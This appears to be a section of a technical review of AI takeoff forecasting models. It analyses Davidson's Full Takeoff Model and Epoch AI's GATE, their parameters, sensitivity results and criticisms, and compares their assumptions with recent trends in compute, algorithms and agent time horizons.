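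Reliability could explain much of the gap between 88% and 26%. Toby Ord's model of AI agents, which Tadepalli cites in support of his conversion, assumes a constant chance of failure for each unit of time a human would need for the task. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds half of the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 5.2 hours, 90% on tasks of up to 2.4 hours, and 99% on tasks of up to 14 minutes. If employers require 80% reliability, the automated share in the example falls from 88% to 47%. If they require 90%, it falls below 26%. These figures fit Anthropic's measurement surprisingly well, but this is partly luck, because the two sets of tasks differ and Anthropic used newer models in August.

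Requiring higher reliability delays automation but doesn't slow its growth, since METR finds the same doubling time for time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability. In Ord's model, an agent's time horizon must double about six more times before it can do at 99% reliability what it now does at 50%, which would take a little over two years at the 131-day pace. Until then, human supervision can partly make up for lower reliability. *OpenAI Just Hit a Milestone on the Road to Self-Improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI.

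In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly decided whether 16 developers could use AI on each of 246 issues from their own software projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The median issue took 1.2 hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, had a horizon of about one hour, so one might have expected AI to complete nearly half of the issues alone. However, the developers worked on large codebases that they knew well, and such work requires context that METR's tasks do not. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of current tools. A repeat with 57 developers in late 2025 was inconclusive, because METR found that developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and that their time reports were unreliable.

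Firms may also decide against automation that works. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this decision for 420 computer-vision tasks, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts about the accuracy each task needs. Good accuracy is often cheap, but the final gains towards near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. A firm therefore stops improving its system when a further gain would cost more than the labour it saves, and people handle the remaining cases. If each firm develops its own system, automation is worthwhile for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of it is partial. The share rises sharply if one provider can spread its development costs over the whole economy. Li and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to language models, but their estimate covers only computer vision.

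Growth models tend not to separate what AI can do from how much it is used, which can distort their starting points. In 2023 Davidson inferred from AI's market value of $10 billion to $100 billion that it could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Epoch AI chose GATE's initial share of 10% so that spending on computation in the model matches actual spending as a share of output. Both estimates of ability are based on spending. If firms adopt AI slowly, a model without adoption delays will understate AI's ability and start the automation curve too low.

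Davidson allows for some delays by narrowing the FLOP gap, reasoning that firms will wait until AI can do whole jobs and then automate them quickly. The reviewer accepts that adding a delay and narrowing the gap both shorten the measured transition, but argues that they produce different paths. In a software intelligence explosion, algorithms can keep improving faster only if developers put each improvement to use sooner than the last. A fixed delay of six months would therefore prevent unlimited acceleration, but narrowing the gap would not.

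### Training thresholds when models keep thinking

T rests on the assumption that the size of a training run determines what AI can do. Reinforcement learning weakens that link. A developer can use trial and error to make a mostly trained language model better at long tasks. The gain depends on whether a computer can check the answer, which is easier for code and mathematics than for much other work. The same number of operations can therefore extend the horizon much further on METR's software tasks than elsewhere, so no single T or elasticity would describe both.

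*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says that training models to act as agents will more likely than not make the horizon grow faster than it did from 2019 to 2024. It also says that the gains of 2024 and 2025 could be a one-time boost from easy improvements. If so, a growth model that projects them forward as ordinary algorithmic progress would reach T too early.

Inference-time compute makes the threshold even less definite, because a model can make up for less training by computing for longer on each task. GATE therefore defines T as the training compute needed to perform all tasks at the lowest running cost. The reviewer thinks this trade-off affects the results so much that Davidson should not have switched it off by default. In the reviewer's analysis, extra inference compute can replace up to about 3 OOMs of training, so AI could do every task with 10^33 FLOP of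 training even if T is 10^36.

With a shortfall of 2 OOMs, however, the model would need 100 to 10,000 times as much compute to run the hardest tasks, because GATE requires one to two OOMs of extra running compute for each OOM of missing training. A stock of chips that could supply a million digital workers for one of those tasks after full training would then supply between 100 and 10,000.

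## Simulation with fixed investment rules: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 was the first simulation to combine a training requirement, gradual automation of tasks and feedback from AI into research. Cotra's earlier biological anchors report forecast when developers could afford the necessary training run, but left out the research that weaker AI systems would do before then.

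The model's main output is the time between AI being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to automate all of them. The median is 2.9 years. Reaching either milestone requires both a capable system and enough chips to replace everyone who does those tasks, though actual use may come later. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% milestone could add about $10 trillion a year.

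### One time step

At the core of the model, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, are three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. They use the same kind of formula as the labour composite described earlier. Each time step runs through this sequence:

1. The model multiplies the efficiency of algorithms, the computation that a dollar buys and the spending on the largest training run. The product is the effective compute of that run.
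2. The automation function converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can perform. In the central case, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36, measured with 2020 algorithms. Research tasks need slightly less.
3. AI takes over those tasks wherever there are enough chips to run it, and people move at once to the tasks that remain.
4. Human and AI researchers improve algorithms and chips, subject to the diminishing returns λ and φ.
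5. Output grows, spending rises at preset rates, and the next step starts from the new totals.

The preset growth rates change once, at a point Davidson calls "wake-up", when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks and investors recognise its economic value. Labour and capital in hardware research then grow at about 17% a year instead of 4%, and human labour in software research at 25% instead of 20%. Spending on the largest training run roughly triples each year while developers devote a growing fraction of the world's chips to it. Once that fraction reaches its cap, spending doubles about every three years.

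Hardware responds slowly to wake-up because its progress depends on cumulative research spending, which includes decades of earlier spending. Davidson's fitted returns give about five doublings of computation per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending, so 17% annual growth in cumulative spending would eventually improve chips by 85% a year. But if growth in annual spending rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to grow faster than 10% a year. A short transition is over by then, so human investment in chip research has little time to affect it.

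Automation works faster. With Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ (a σ of two thirds), automating half of all tasks at least doubles output, because people concentrate on the other half. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half would raise output eightfold. Automating three quarters of tasks multiplies output by 4 to 64, depending on how much AI labour is available. The same multiples apply to research, where they combine with the growth in human effort. If human investment and AI each double the input to hardware research, that input quadruples.

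The model also reserves a fixed share of tasks for machinery, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra machinery would raise output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives a similar limit of about fourfold for output. In software research, computation for experiments fills the role of machinery.

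The chips needed to run AI rarely limit automation in the central case. Davidson calculates that by the time developers can afford a training run of 10^36 FLOP, they could run around 10 trillion copies of the resulting system. If the training requirement were below 10^28 FLOP, they might have too few copies to speed up research much.

### From eight years to three

Davidson reached the three-year median in stages, which give a first indication of what drives it:

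| Version of the calculation | Approximate time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple model of human investment, without AI automation | 8 years |
| Full model of human investment, still without AI automation | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Monte Carlo analysis, which excludes low values of T combined with wide gaps | 4 years |
| Monte Carlo analysis, which also allows research to be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

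Feedback from automation makes the largest difference, cutting the transition from 12 years to 5. Davidson's method of sampling the inputs cuts it further, to three years. He rejects combinations that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, which lowers the median FLOP gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The three-year headline figure therefore depends partly on what AI could do in 2023, when he applied that test.

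Most of the acceleration comes late. In the median results, five years before full automation, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.4 years, computation per dollar every 2.7 years, and world output every 8.4 years. One year before full automation, these doubling times have fallen to 0.2, 0.3, and 0.7 years. Davidson warns that the model exaggerates economic growth because it omits delays in deployment.

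### Which inputs move the date and which the duration

Davidson ranked the inputs with a one-at-a-time analysis, moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value. These are the most important for the duration, in order:

1. the training requirement, T
2. the FLOP gap
3. the penalty for running research in parallel, which λ expresses
4. returns to software research
5. how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy
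6. how far cognitive tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. how much training developers can replace by letting AI think longer

Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* says the parameter ranking on the accompanying website comes from a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. The ranking still helps explain how the model works.

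T's top ranking is surprising, because in the earlier worked timeline it changed the date but not the duration. Here it affects the duration in two ways. First, a low T rules out a wide gap, since today's AI can't readily do 20% of tasks. Second, with a low T, developers begin crossing the gap while the largest training run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips. Davidson estimated in 2023 that they could increase this fraction by 3 to 4 OOMs, and that by 2030 only 1 to 2 OOMs would remain. With a low T, they could therefore cross much of the gap by buying or reassigning chips.

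The gap affects the duration more directly, because it is the distance to cover. Davidson's simple model of human investment shows how strong this effect is. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the fraction of chips rises, and by 0.4 afterwards. The table below varies one input at a time in that model, using Davidson's central values and illustrative ranges:

| Input | Low | Central | High | Duration at low value | Duration at high value |
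|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP gap (OOMs) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1.4 years | 17.5 years |
| Room to raise the fraction of chips (OOMs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 years | 5.7 years |
| Returns to software research | 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 9.1 years | 5.6 years |
| Returns to hardware research | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9.0 years | 6.4 years |

The central duration is 7.5 years. Varying the gap across its range changes the duration by 16 years, and no other input changes it by more than about 4. Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 orders of magnitude more than doubles the time needed to cross it, from about 3 years to 7.5, because the boost from a rising fraction of chips runs out. This simple version understates the importance of returns to research, which have a larger effect once AI adds to the research effort.

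That helps explain why the parallelization penalty ranks third. Doubling research effort speeds up progress only modestly whatever λ is, but AI could multiply the effort by a thousand. A thousandfold increase speeds up progress about 126-fold if λ is 0.7 and about 16-fold if λ is 0.4.

For the date of full automation, T matters most and the gap has the opposite effect from the one it has on duration. Davidson compares three cases with the dates that Cotra's framework gives for transformative AI, a slightly lower bar:

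| T, with 2020 algorithms | FLOP gap | Cotra's framework | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

Six extra OOMs of T delay the date by 19 years in Cotra's framework and by 12 in Davidson's, partly because the gap widens from 3 to 6 OOMs as T rises. A wider gap makes full automation arrive earlier when T is fixed, as in the worked timeline. An input value that is "aggressive" for the duration can therefore be conservative for the date, so users of the interactive version have to judge the two effects separately.

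Some of the gap's influence on the date comes from a choice about the shape of the automation function. Davidson estimates two points on the curve, at 20% and 100% of tasks, and the model's code places the other thresholds by scaling the distance between them. The next table shows where they fall in the central case and in a case with a higher T and the same requirement for 20%:

| Share of tasks | T of 10^36, gap of 4 OOMs | T of 10^39, gap of 7 OOMs |
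|---|---|---|
| First tasks | 10^30 FLOP | 10^28.5 FLOP |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

Making the last tasks a thousand times harder makes the first 5% about twelve times easier. Wake-up occurs at 6%, so investment also surges earlier. This link is an artifact of the model's curve, since learning that the final tasks need expensive reinforcement learning would be no reason to think that the simplest office work had become easier to automate. If the curve's early thresholds were set independently, the gap would have less influence on the date but would keep most of its effect on the duration.

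### The Monte Carlo analysis

The Monte Carlo analysis varies the inputs together in 10,000 simulations. Each input except T has a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each half. For a gap between 1 and 8 OOMs with a best guess of 4, this would put the middle half of the draws between 2.5 and 6 OOMs before any rejections. No draw can fall outside the range, even if the true value does.

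T comes from Cotra's distribution, which Davidson shifted up by one order of magnitude because full automation is more demanding than the transformative AI Cotra forecast. He also cut from 10% to 4% the probability that training needs more computation than evolution used. When a combination of inputs implies too much automation today, he keeps T and redraws the others, because Cotra's distribution already reflects the limits of current AI.

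Davidson assumes that some of the inputs are correlated. The growth rates of different kinds of AI investment have a strong correlation with each other, and T has a medium correlation with both the gap and investment growth. He links T to investment growth because a cheaper goal lets spending start from a lower base and rise faster. He thinks he overestimated these correlations, which would make the extreme results too extreme.

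Davidson ran a second analysis with a median T of about 10^31 FLOP, five OOMs lower, for readers who find 10^36 too high:

| Percentile | Full automation, median T of 10^36 | Full automation, median T of 10^31 | Duration, median T of 10^36 | Duration, median T of 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
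| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

Lowering the median T by 5 OOMs brings the median date forward by almost ten years and shortens the median duration by 1.2 years, or about 40%. This large relative effect on the duration fits the high rank of T. The duration columns include only simulations that reach full automation by 2100, so they leave out the slowest ones. The model's *Monte Carlo analysis* page puts the probability of reaching full automation by 2100 at 89% in the main analysis.

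The same page gives a median year of 2038.3 for 20% automation and 2043.3 for full automation. These medians are five years apart, but the median time between the two milestones is 2.9 years. The figures are consistent because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians. A few very long transitions raise the mean duration to 5.1 years.

Other definitions of the transition give similar medians. Annual growth in world output takes 2.4 years to rise from 5% to 20%. The transition for research tasks alone takes 4.3 years, which is longer because AI often reaches 20% of research well before it reaches 20% of the economy. The page also gives a 74% probability of "slow takeoff". *Takeoff speeds report* quotes a definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles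 within a single year. If the page uses that definition, a takeoff that lasts only about three years can count as slow.

Davidson's own forecast is wider than the model's. He keeps the median at 3 years but moves the 10th percentile from 0.8 years to 0.3 and the 90th from 12.5 to 20. He adjusts these by eye to allow for sudden jumps in ability and for delays that the model leaves out.

### Criticisms and replies

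*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* calls the FLOP gap probably the model's most important input, whereas Davidson ranks it second. The reviewer also objects that ranking inputs by varying one at a time can mislead, and asks for three other measures: the effect of each input averaged over the values of all the others, the same average for every pair of inputs, and the correlation between each input and the outcome across the Monte Carlo runs. These measures resemble the Sobol indices described earlier. Davidson's correlated sampling partly addresses the problem in the forecasts, but his ranking still comes from varying one input at a time.

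Correlation also makes the model less informative about the trade-off between date and duration. Davidson concludes that, for a given T, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI, which follows when only the gap changes. But if the later tasks are hard because they lack good training data, the gap would be wide, and AI might also contribute less to research and attract less investment. The takeoff would then be slow and AGI would arrive late.

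Davidson relied on judgement for several inputs because no historical record can supply their ranges. The reviewer compares the exercise to someone in 1750 forecasting the Industrial Revolution without knowing about electricity or aircraft, and regrets that nobody had validated the model. The reviewer suggests starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicts the next ten years, and also listing its earliest surprising predictions. Davidson accepts much of this. He calls his treatment of investment "hacky" because the model doesn't represent the incentives of the companies that invest, and he offers the interactive version so that others can enter their own values. Epoch AI's later model, GATE, replaced the preset spending rates with optimized investment and made rapid expansion costly.

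Bottlenecks could make takeoff slower than the model predicts. Davidson represents them through ρ and through the share of tasks reserved for machinery. The reviewer says this share also stands in for limits on robotics. The model has no parameter that stands in for limits on training data, which might be quick or slow to expand. It also assumes that people move immediately from automated jobs to the remaining ones, which Davidson considers important only if AI takes over whole jobs before it can do everything.

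Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes the ability to divide and recombine work as a missing parameter in models of technology. Davidson's λ, a fixed exponent, partly captures this ability. It is unclear whether the same exponent would hold if the research workforce grew a thousandfold in a few years. A lower value would slow the model's takeoff considerably.

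Davidson replies that deployment delays should be short where they matter most for the simulation. AI research and chip production don't face customers, so they meet less regulation and distrust. He expects longer delays elsewhere, but their effect on the measured duration of takeoff is ambiguous. If firms take years to adopt weak AI and months to adopt strong AI, the economic impact could arrive more suddenly than the abilities did. With all the frictions included, he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than the model predicts.

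The reviewer worries more about sudden progress. New ways of prompting or training models to reason in steps might "push us rapidly over the finish line", and a smooth efficiency multiplier can't represent that kind of advance. Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Mostly because of such jumps, he adds about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than one year. But the reviewer thinks that if a model of this kind applies, takeoff could be slower than Davidson predicts, because the gap is probably wider.

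Despite these objections, a later review that appears with *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* calls the simulation "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

### The record since 2023

The table compares the growth rates Davidson preset for the years just after wake-up with the observed trends cited in earlier sections. The figure for recent spending is the 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute with the effect of cheaper computation removed, so it also includes the effect of longer training runs.

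| Growth per year | Davidson, just after wake-up | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | about 3-fold | about 3.5-fold |
| Computation per dollar | about 1.3-fold | about 1.3-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.4-fold | about 2.7-fold |
| Effective compute in the largest run | about 5-fold (0.7 OOMs) | about 12-fold (1.1 OOMs) |

The model's assumptions about hardware and the rate of spending growth have held up well, but its timing of that growth has not. The median simulation puts wake-up in mid-2036, and only a tenth of simulations put it before about August 2026. But Ho and Whitfill's estimate of OpenAI's spending on computation implies growth of about 3.7-fold a year from late 2022 to 2025. Companies were already spending as the model assumes they will after wake-up, more than a decade before its median date. In the model, investors respond to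 tasks that AI can already automate, whereas real investors also pay for what they expect it to do later.

Algorithms account for most of the remaining difference. Davidson knew in 2023 that algorithms in most measured domains doubled in efficiency every one to two years. He followed Cotra in assuming a doubling time of 2.5 years for AGI training, in case progress there was slower, and estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. His value of 1.25 for returns to research could still be right. At that value, a 2.7-fold yearly improvement requires research input to grow by about 79% a year in continuously compounded terms. Staff across the sector have grown by about 23%, close to Davidson's 25%, but staff at leading laboratories have grown by about 86%.

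A rough update of Davidson's central case, with T and the gap unchanged, brings full automation well before his date of 2044. If the largest training run reached 7 × 10^26 FLOP by October 2026, as the trend implies, algorithmic gains since 2020 would make it equivalent to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 2.4 OOMs short of the 20% milestone and 6.4 OOMs short of T. At the recent growth rate of 1.1 OOMs a year, AI would reach 20% of tasks around the start of 2029 and all of them in late 2032, even without acceleration from automated research. If spending growth fell now to Davidson's later rate of one doubling every three years, the dates would be about 2030 and 2036.

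The values of T and the gap themselves are harder to assess. Under the central automation function, a system at 4 × 10^29 FLOP would not yet automate anything. But Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. AI reaches 20% of research tasks by late 2026 in only a tenth of the Monte Carlo simulations. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's figure covers only one company and includes no chip design, in addition to the limits noted earlier. But it suggests that useful automation of research starts at less effective compute than the central case assumes.

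Evidence of an early start can't show whether T is too high or the gap is too narrow. Suppose AI really can do 20% of research tasks at today's level. If T is still 10^36 FLOP, the gap for research is 6.4 OOMs, which would take about six years to cross at the recent pace. If the gap is instead 4 OOMs, T is about 10^33.6 FLOP, and crossing the gap at the same pace would take less than four years.

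## Simulation with optimised investment: Epoch AI's GATE model

In GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, an imaginary planner makes every investment decision, whereas Davidson's model uses preset spending rates. The planner runs the world economy for the benefit of an average household. Each year it divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides the available computation between training AI and running it. Because the planner knows in advance how automation will unfold, it may spend heavily on AI years before AI earns anything. The training requirement, T, therefore affects how much the planner is willing to spend to reach full automation, as well as setting how much effective compute full automation takes.

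### Buying chips

Let C be effective compute and S software efficiency. Well below the physical limits on computation, Epoch AI writes the change in C over time as

change in C per year = (growth rate of S) × C − 0.3 × C + H × S × (new chips, in dollars)

H is hardware efficiency, the number of operations a year that a dollar's worth of new chips can perform. The second term accounts for the 30% of chips that fail or need replacing each year. Software progress multiplies all of C, while hardware progress affects only new chips, through the last term.

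Rapid expansion costs extra because factories, lithography machines and data centres take time to build. If the economy adds x times the existing stock in a year, the bill, as a multiple of what the existing stock would cost to replace, is

[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a)

The adjustment timescale, a, is 2 years by default, with a range of 1 to 4. This is based on a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The exponent χ is 4, with a range of 3 to 5. It has a weaker basis, a judgement that chips are harder to scale up than ordinary capital, for which GATE uses the standard quadratic costs.

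The next table applies the formula to GATE's starting stock of 10^28 operations a year, which would cost $10 billion to replace at the default price. It compares annual spending of $200 billion, roughly what AI companies spent in 2024, with $20 trillion.

| Adjustment costs | Added per year for $200 billion | Added per year for $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Default (χ = 4, a = 2) | 1.3 times the stock | 5.1 times |
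| χ = 3 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| χ = 5 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| a = 1 year | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| a = 4 years | 0.8 | 3.1 |

In the default case, spending 100 times as much makes the stock grow only four times as fast. About $13 billion of the first $200 billion buys chips, and the rest is the extra cost of expanding the stock quickly.

The default values are poorly matched here, because one year's spending is 20 times the value of the stock it expands. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the starting stock tenfold on the grounds that AI can't use all of the world's computing capacity. With a starting stock of 10^29 operations a year, the top of the range, the same $200 billion would buy four times as many chips. The starting stock can therefore matter a good deal in the model's first years, even though it looks like a minor accounting detail.

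Adjustment costs also widen the gap between hardware and software. Doubling H has the same effect on the growth of the stock as doubling the budget, so in the default case it raises the yearly addition by 26%, from 1.28 to 1.62 times the stock. Doubling S doubles the effective compute of every chip at once. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub calls this asymmetry central to the economics of investment and says he knows of no earlier model that includes it.

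### Buying research

GATE uses the law of research progress given earlier, with money as the input. It then multiplies the growth rate by the room for improvement that is left:

room left = log(ceiling / current efficiency) / log(ceiling / starting efficiency)

By default, GATE caps hardware improvement at 100,000-fold, with a range from 1,000-fold to 10-million-fold, and software improvement at 10,000-fold. These caps slow research long before it reaches them. After a tenfold gain, software progress runs at 75% of the speed it would have without a cap. At the same point, it runs at 41% with the paper's lowest software cap, 50-fold, and at 88% with the highest, 100-million-fold.

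The research exponents need some care. The conversion from labour to money described earlier lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14 for both hardware and software, but the paper calculates φ from the original 0.4:

- hardware: φ = 0.4 / 5.2 = 0.0769, so returns to money are 0.14 / 0.0769 ≈ 1.8
- software: φ = 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32, so returns to money are 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 0.44

Both are about a third of the labour returns they are derived from, and the software return falls from above 1 to well below 1. Epoch AI's online documentation, however, lists default returns of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software with the same λ of 0.14, which would imply φ values of 0.027 and 0.112. It also says that the hardware figure compares computation per dollar with cumulative research spending in real dollars, in which case it would already be a return to money and would need no conversion.

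The two readings produce noticeably different models. The table shows how fast efficiency would grow after a 100-fold improvement, starting from GATE's initial rates of 70% a year for software and 27.5% for hardware:

| Growth per year after a 100-fold gain | φ from the paper | φ implied by the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Software, research budget unchanged | 8% | 21% |
| Software, budget 100 times as large | 15% | 40% |
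| Hardware, research budget unchanged | 12% | 15% |
| Hardware, budget 100 times as large | 22% | 28% |

Software progress is more sensitive to the choice, and under the paper's values it slows sharply whatever the planner does. The low λ is a large part of the reason, because a tenfold increase in the budget makes research only 38% faster (10^0.14 ≈ 1.38).

Other software inputs also differ between the places where Epoch AI prints them:

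| Software input | Table in the paper | Text of the paper | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.0625 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Research spending at the start | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Ceiling on efficiency | 10^4 | 10^5 | 10^4 |
| Range for the ceiling | 50 to 10^8 | 50 to 10^8 | 100 to 10^12 |

Of the values in the first two rows, only a λ of 0.14 and spending of $5 billion produce the paper's constant for the overall pace of software research, 0.0307, so these are the right ones. The paper's table lists 0.14 as the lower end of the range for λ, which is higher than the default it lists, so someone probably swapped the two numbers. Nothing shows which range for the ceiling is right, and the documentation allows software to improve 10,000 times further than the paper does.

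### How much training automation takes

GATE sets the FLOP gap as a fraction of the initial distance to T. The default fraction is 0.55, with a range of 0.4 to 0.8. At the default T of 10^36.5 FLOP, the gap is 5.9 orders of magnitude, measured from GATE's starting share of 10% of tasks. Measured from 20%, as in Davidson's model, the gap is 5.3 orders of magnitude, compared with his central value of 4.

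The default fraction is based on a guess about when AI will automate work. Epoch AI cites studies suggesting that AI could automate a substantial share of work within a decade, and notes that training runs would grow by about 5 OOMs in that time on current trends. That puts the start of further automation at about 10^30.5 FLOP. For the low end of the range, Epoch AI assumes that 2 OOMs could take AI from insignificance to automating half of the economy. These estimates aren't based on measurements of task difficulty, and Epoch AI calls its evidence weak.

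By default, longer computation can replace up to 2.5 OOMs of training, at 100,000 times the running cost. The largest run therefore has to grow by less than the distance to T suggests:

| Setting | OOMs of growth before automation rises above 10% | OOMs of growth before full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| T of 10^33 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| T of 10^41 | 4.4 | 12.8 |
| Gap fraction of 0.4 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
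| Gap fraction of 0.8 | none | 8.3 |
| Least use of longer computation | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| Most use of longer computation | none | 3.8 |

The last two rows combine the extremes of how much extra running computation is useful (10^3 to 10^7 times) and how many OOMs of it replace one OOM of training (4 to 1). Together, these two parameters move the point of full automation by 6.3 OOMs, not far short of the 8 OOMs for T, although Epoch AI doesn't name them among its most important.

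Their effect on output should be smaller, because a task that AI can only just do takes a huge amount of computation. In GATE, replacing one worker takes at least 10^15 operations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. If AI can do the hardest task only by computing for as long as the model allows, the requirement rises to 10^29 operations, ten times the starting stock of compute. Longer computation therefore makes full automation possible well before there is enough compute to make it practical.

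The software ceiling determines how much chips must improve to make full automation possible. In the default case, full automation takes a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP. If software had improved 10,000-fold, that would be 10^30 actual operations, which $1 trillion worth of 2025 chips could perform in a year. If software could improve only 50-fold, the run would take $200 trillion worth of chips, almost two years of world output, unless hardware improved too. The physical limit on computation is irrelevant in both cases. Epoch AI sets it at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, based on how much heat the Earth can shed. The limit could delay full automation only if T were near the top of its range and the limit were near the bottom of its own, about 10^35.

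### Output and the planner's choices

Human and AI labour on all tasks form a composite with a ρ of −0.65, and output is

output = constant × (labour composite)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

Epoch AI took ρ from estimates of σ for whole economies, which range from 0.45 to 0.87, and allows values of ρ from −5 to −0.2. By the formula for mobile workers given earlier, unlimited AI on 90% of tasks would raise the composite 16-fold at ρ = −5 and a million-fold at ρ = −0.2. Output rises less than the composite if capital stays fixed. A 100-fold rise in the composite then raises output 20-fold, or sixfold with the highest capital exponent that Epoch AI allows, 0.6.

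The planner maximizes the household's satisfaction from consumption over time. The household has a discount rate of 5% a year (range 3% to 7%) and a parameter η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, of 1.45 (range 1 to 6). The range for η matters a lot because, to a household that is ten times richer, an extra dollar is worth 10^(−η) as much as before, which is 10% if η is 1, 3.5% at the default and a millionth if η is 6. A planner with a high η therefore has little reason to give up consumption now to increase it later, when the household will already be rich.

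Because no formula gives the best plan, GATE's software starts from a guess and improves it step by step, adjusting five values for each of 160 simulated years, or 800 in all. It can settle on a plan that isn't the best one, and extreme values of ρ, η or the FLOP gap make this more likely. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the parameters slightly and check whether the result persists. Anyone ranking GATE's inputs would need to do the same, because errors in the search could be mistaken for the effects of changing an input.

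### Published results

In its first test runs of GATE, Epoch AI found that investment in computation could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level then. During automation, economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the economy accumulates enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic.

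GATE's results vary widely across these runs, but Epoch AI doesn't say which inputs produce 6% growth and which produce 60%. Neither the paper nor the documentation formally ranks the inputs. In the documentation, Epoch AI does name four as the most important "in our experience": T, the FLOP gap fraction, and the returns to hardware and software research. It also promises a sensitivity analysis. The interactive version offers preset bundles at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, but each bundle changes many inputs at once, so users can't tell which one is responsible for a change in the results.

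The other published statements about sensitivity come from descriptions of the model and its options:

| Input | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| FLOP gap | Main influence on whether automation is abrupt or gradual |
| Discount rate and η | Change how aggressively the planner invests in AI research |
| Adjustment costs | Limit how quickly the chip stock can grow |
| ρ | Determines whether partial automation quickly raises output |
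| Workers' ability to change tasks | Modest effect on the path of output growth |
| Doubt about full automation | Less investment, slower automation and slower growth |
| Highest share of tasks AI can ever do | Similar dynamics up to that share, provided it is large enough |

Workers' mobility has only a modest effect in GATE, even though it changed the theoretical ceiling on the labour composite by up to tenfold. That ceiling assumes unlimited AI labour, which GATE's planner never has, and the difference disappears once AI can do every task.

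### How foresight changes the sensitivities

When spending follows preset rates, a lower T mostly shortens the distance to full automation. A planner with foresight also spends faster, because the reward is closer. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run has to grow by 8.3 OOMs and grows by 1 OOM a year, so full automation takes 8.3 years. If the growth rate is fixed, lowering or raising T by 2 OOMs changes this to 6.3 or 10.3 years. If the planner raises growth to 1.2 OOMs a year when T is low and cuts it to 0.8 when T is high, full automation takes 5.3 or 12.9 years. The range nearly doubles, from 4 to 7.6 years, though the uncertainty about T is the same.

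Adjustment costs limit this response. With an exponent of 4, expanding the chip stock 20% faster costs about twice as much when expansion is already rapid. Steep costs also give the planner a reason to start early and spread purchases over many years, which helps explain the large investment in AI in the first year of the default run. Because the planner has foresight, χ, η and the discount rate affect the date of full automation. Davidson's model has no counterpart to η or the discount rate.

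The planner's certainty about T probably exaggerates T's role. In a Monte Carlo analysis of GATE, each simulated planner would know the T of its own world and spend accordingly. Real investors don't know T, so they would spend about the same whether T was low or high, at least until the results began to differ. Their spending would depend on what they believed T to be, and the true T would affect only how much that spending achieved.

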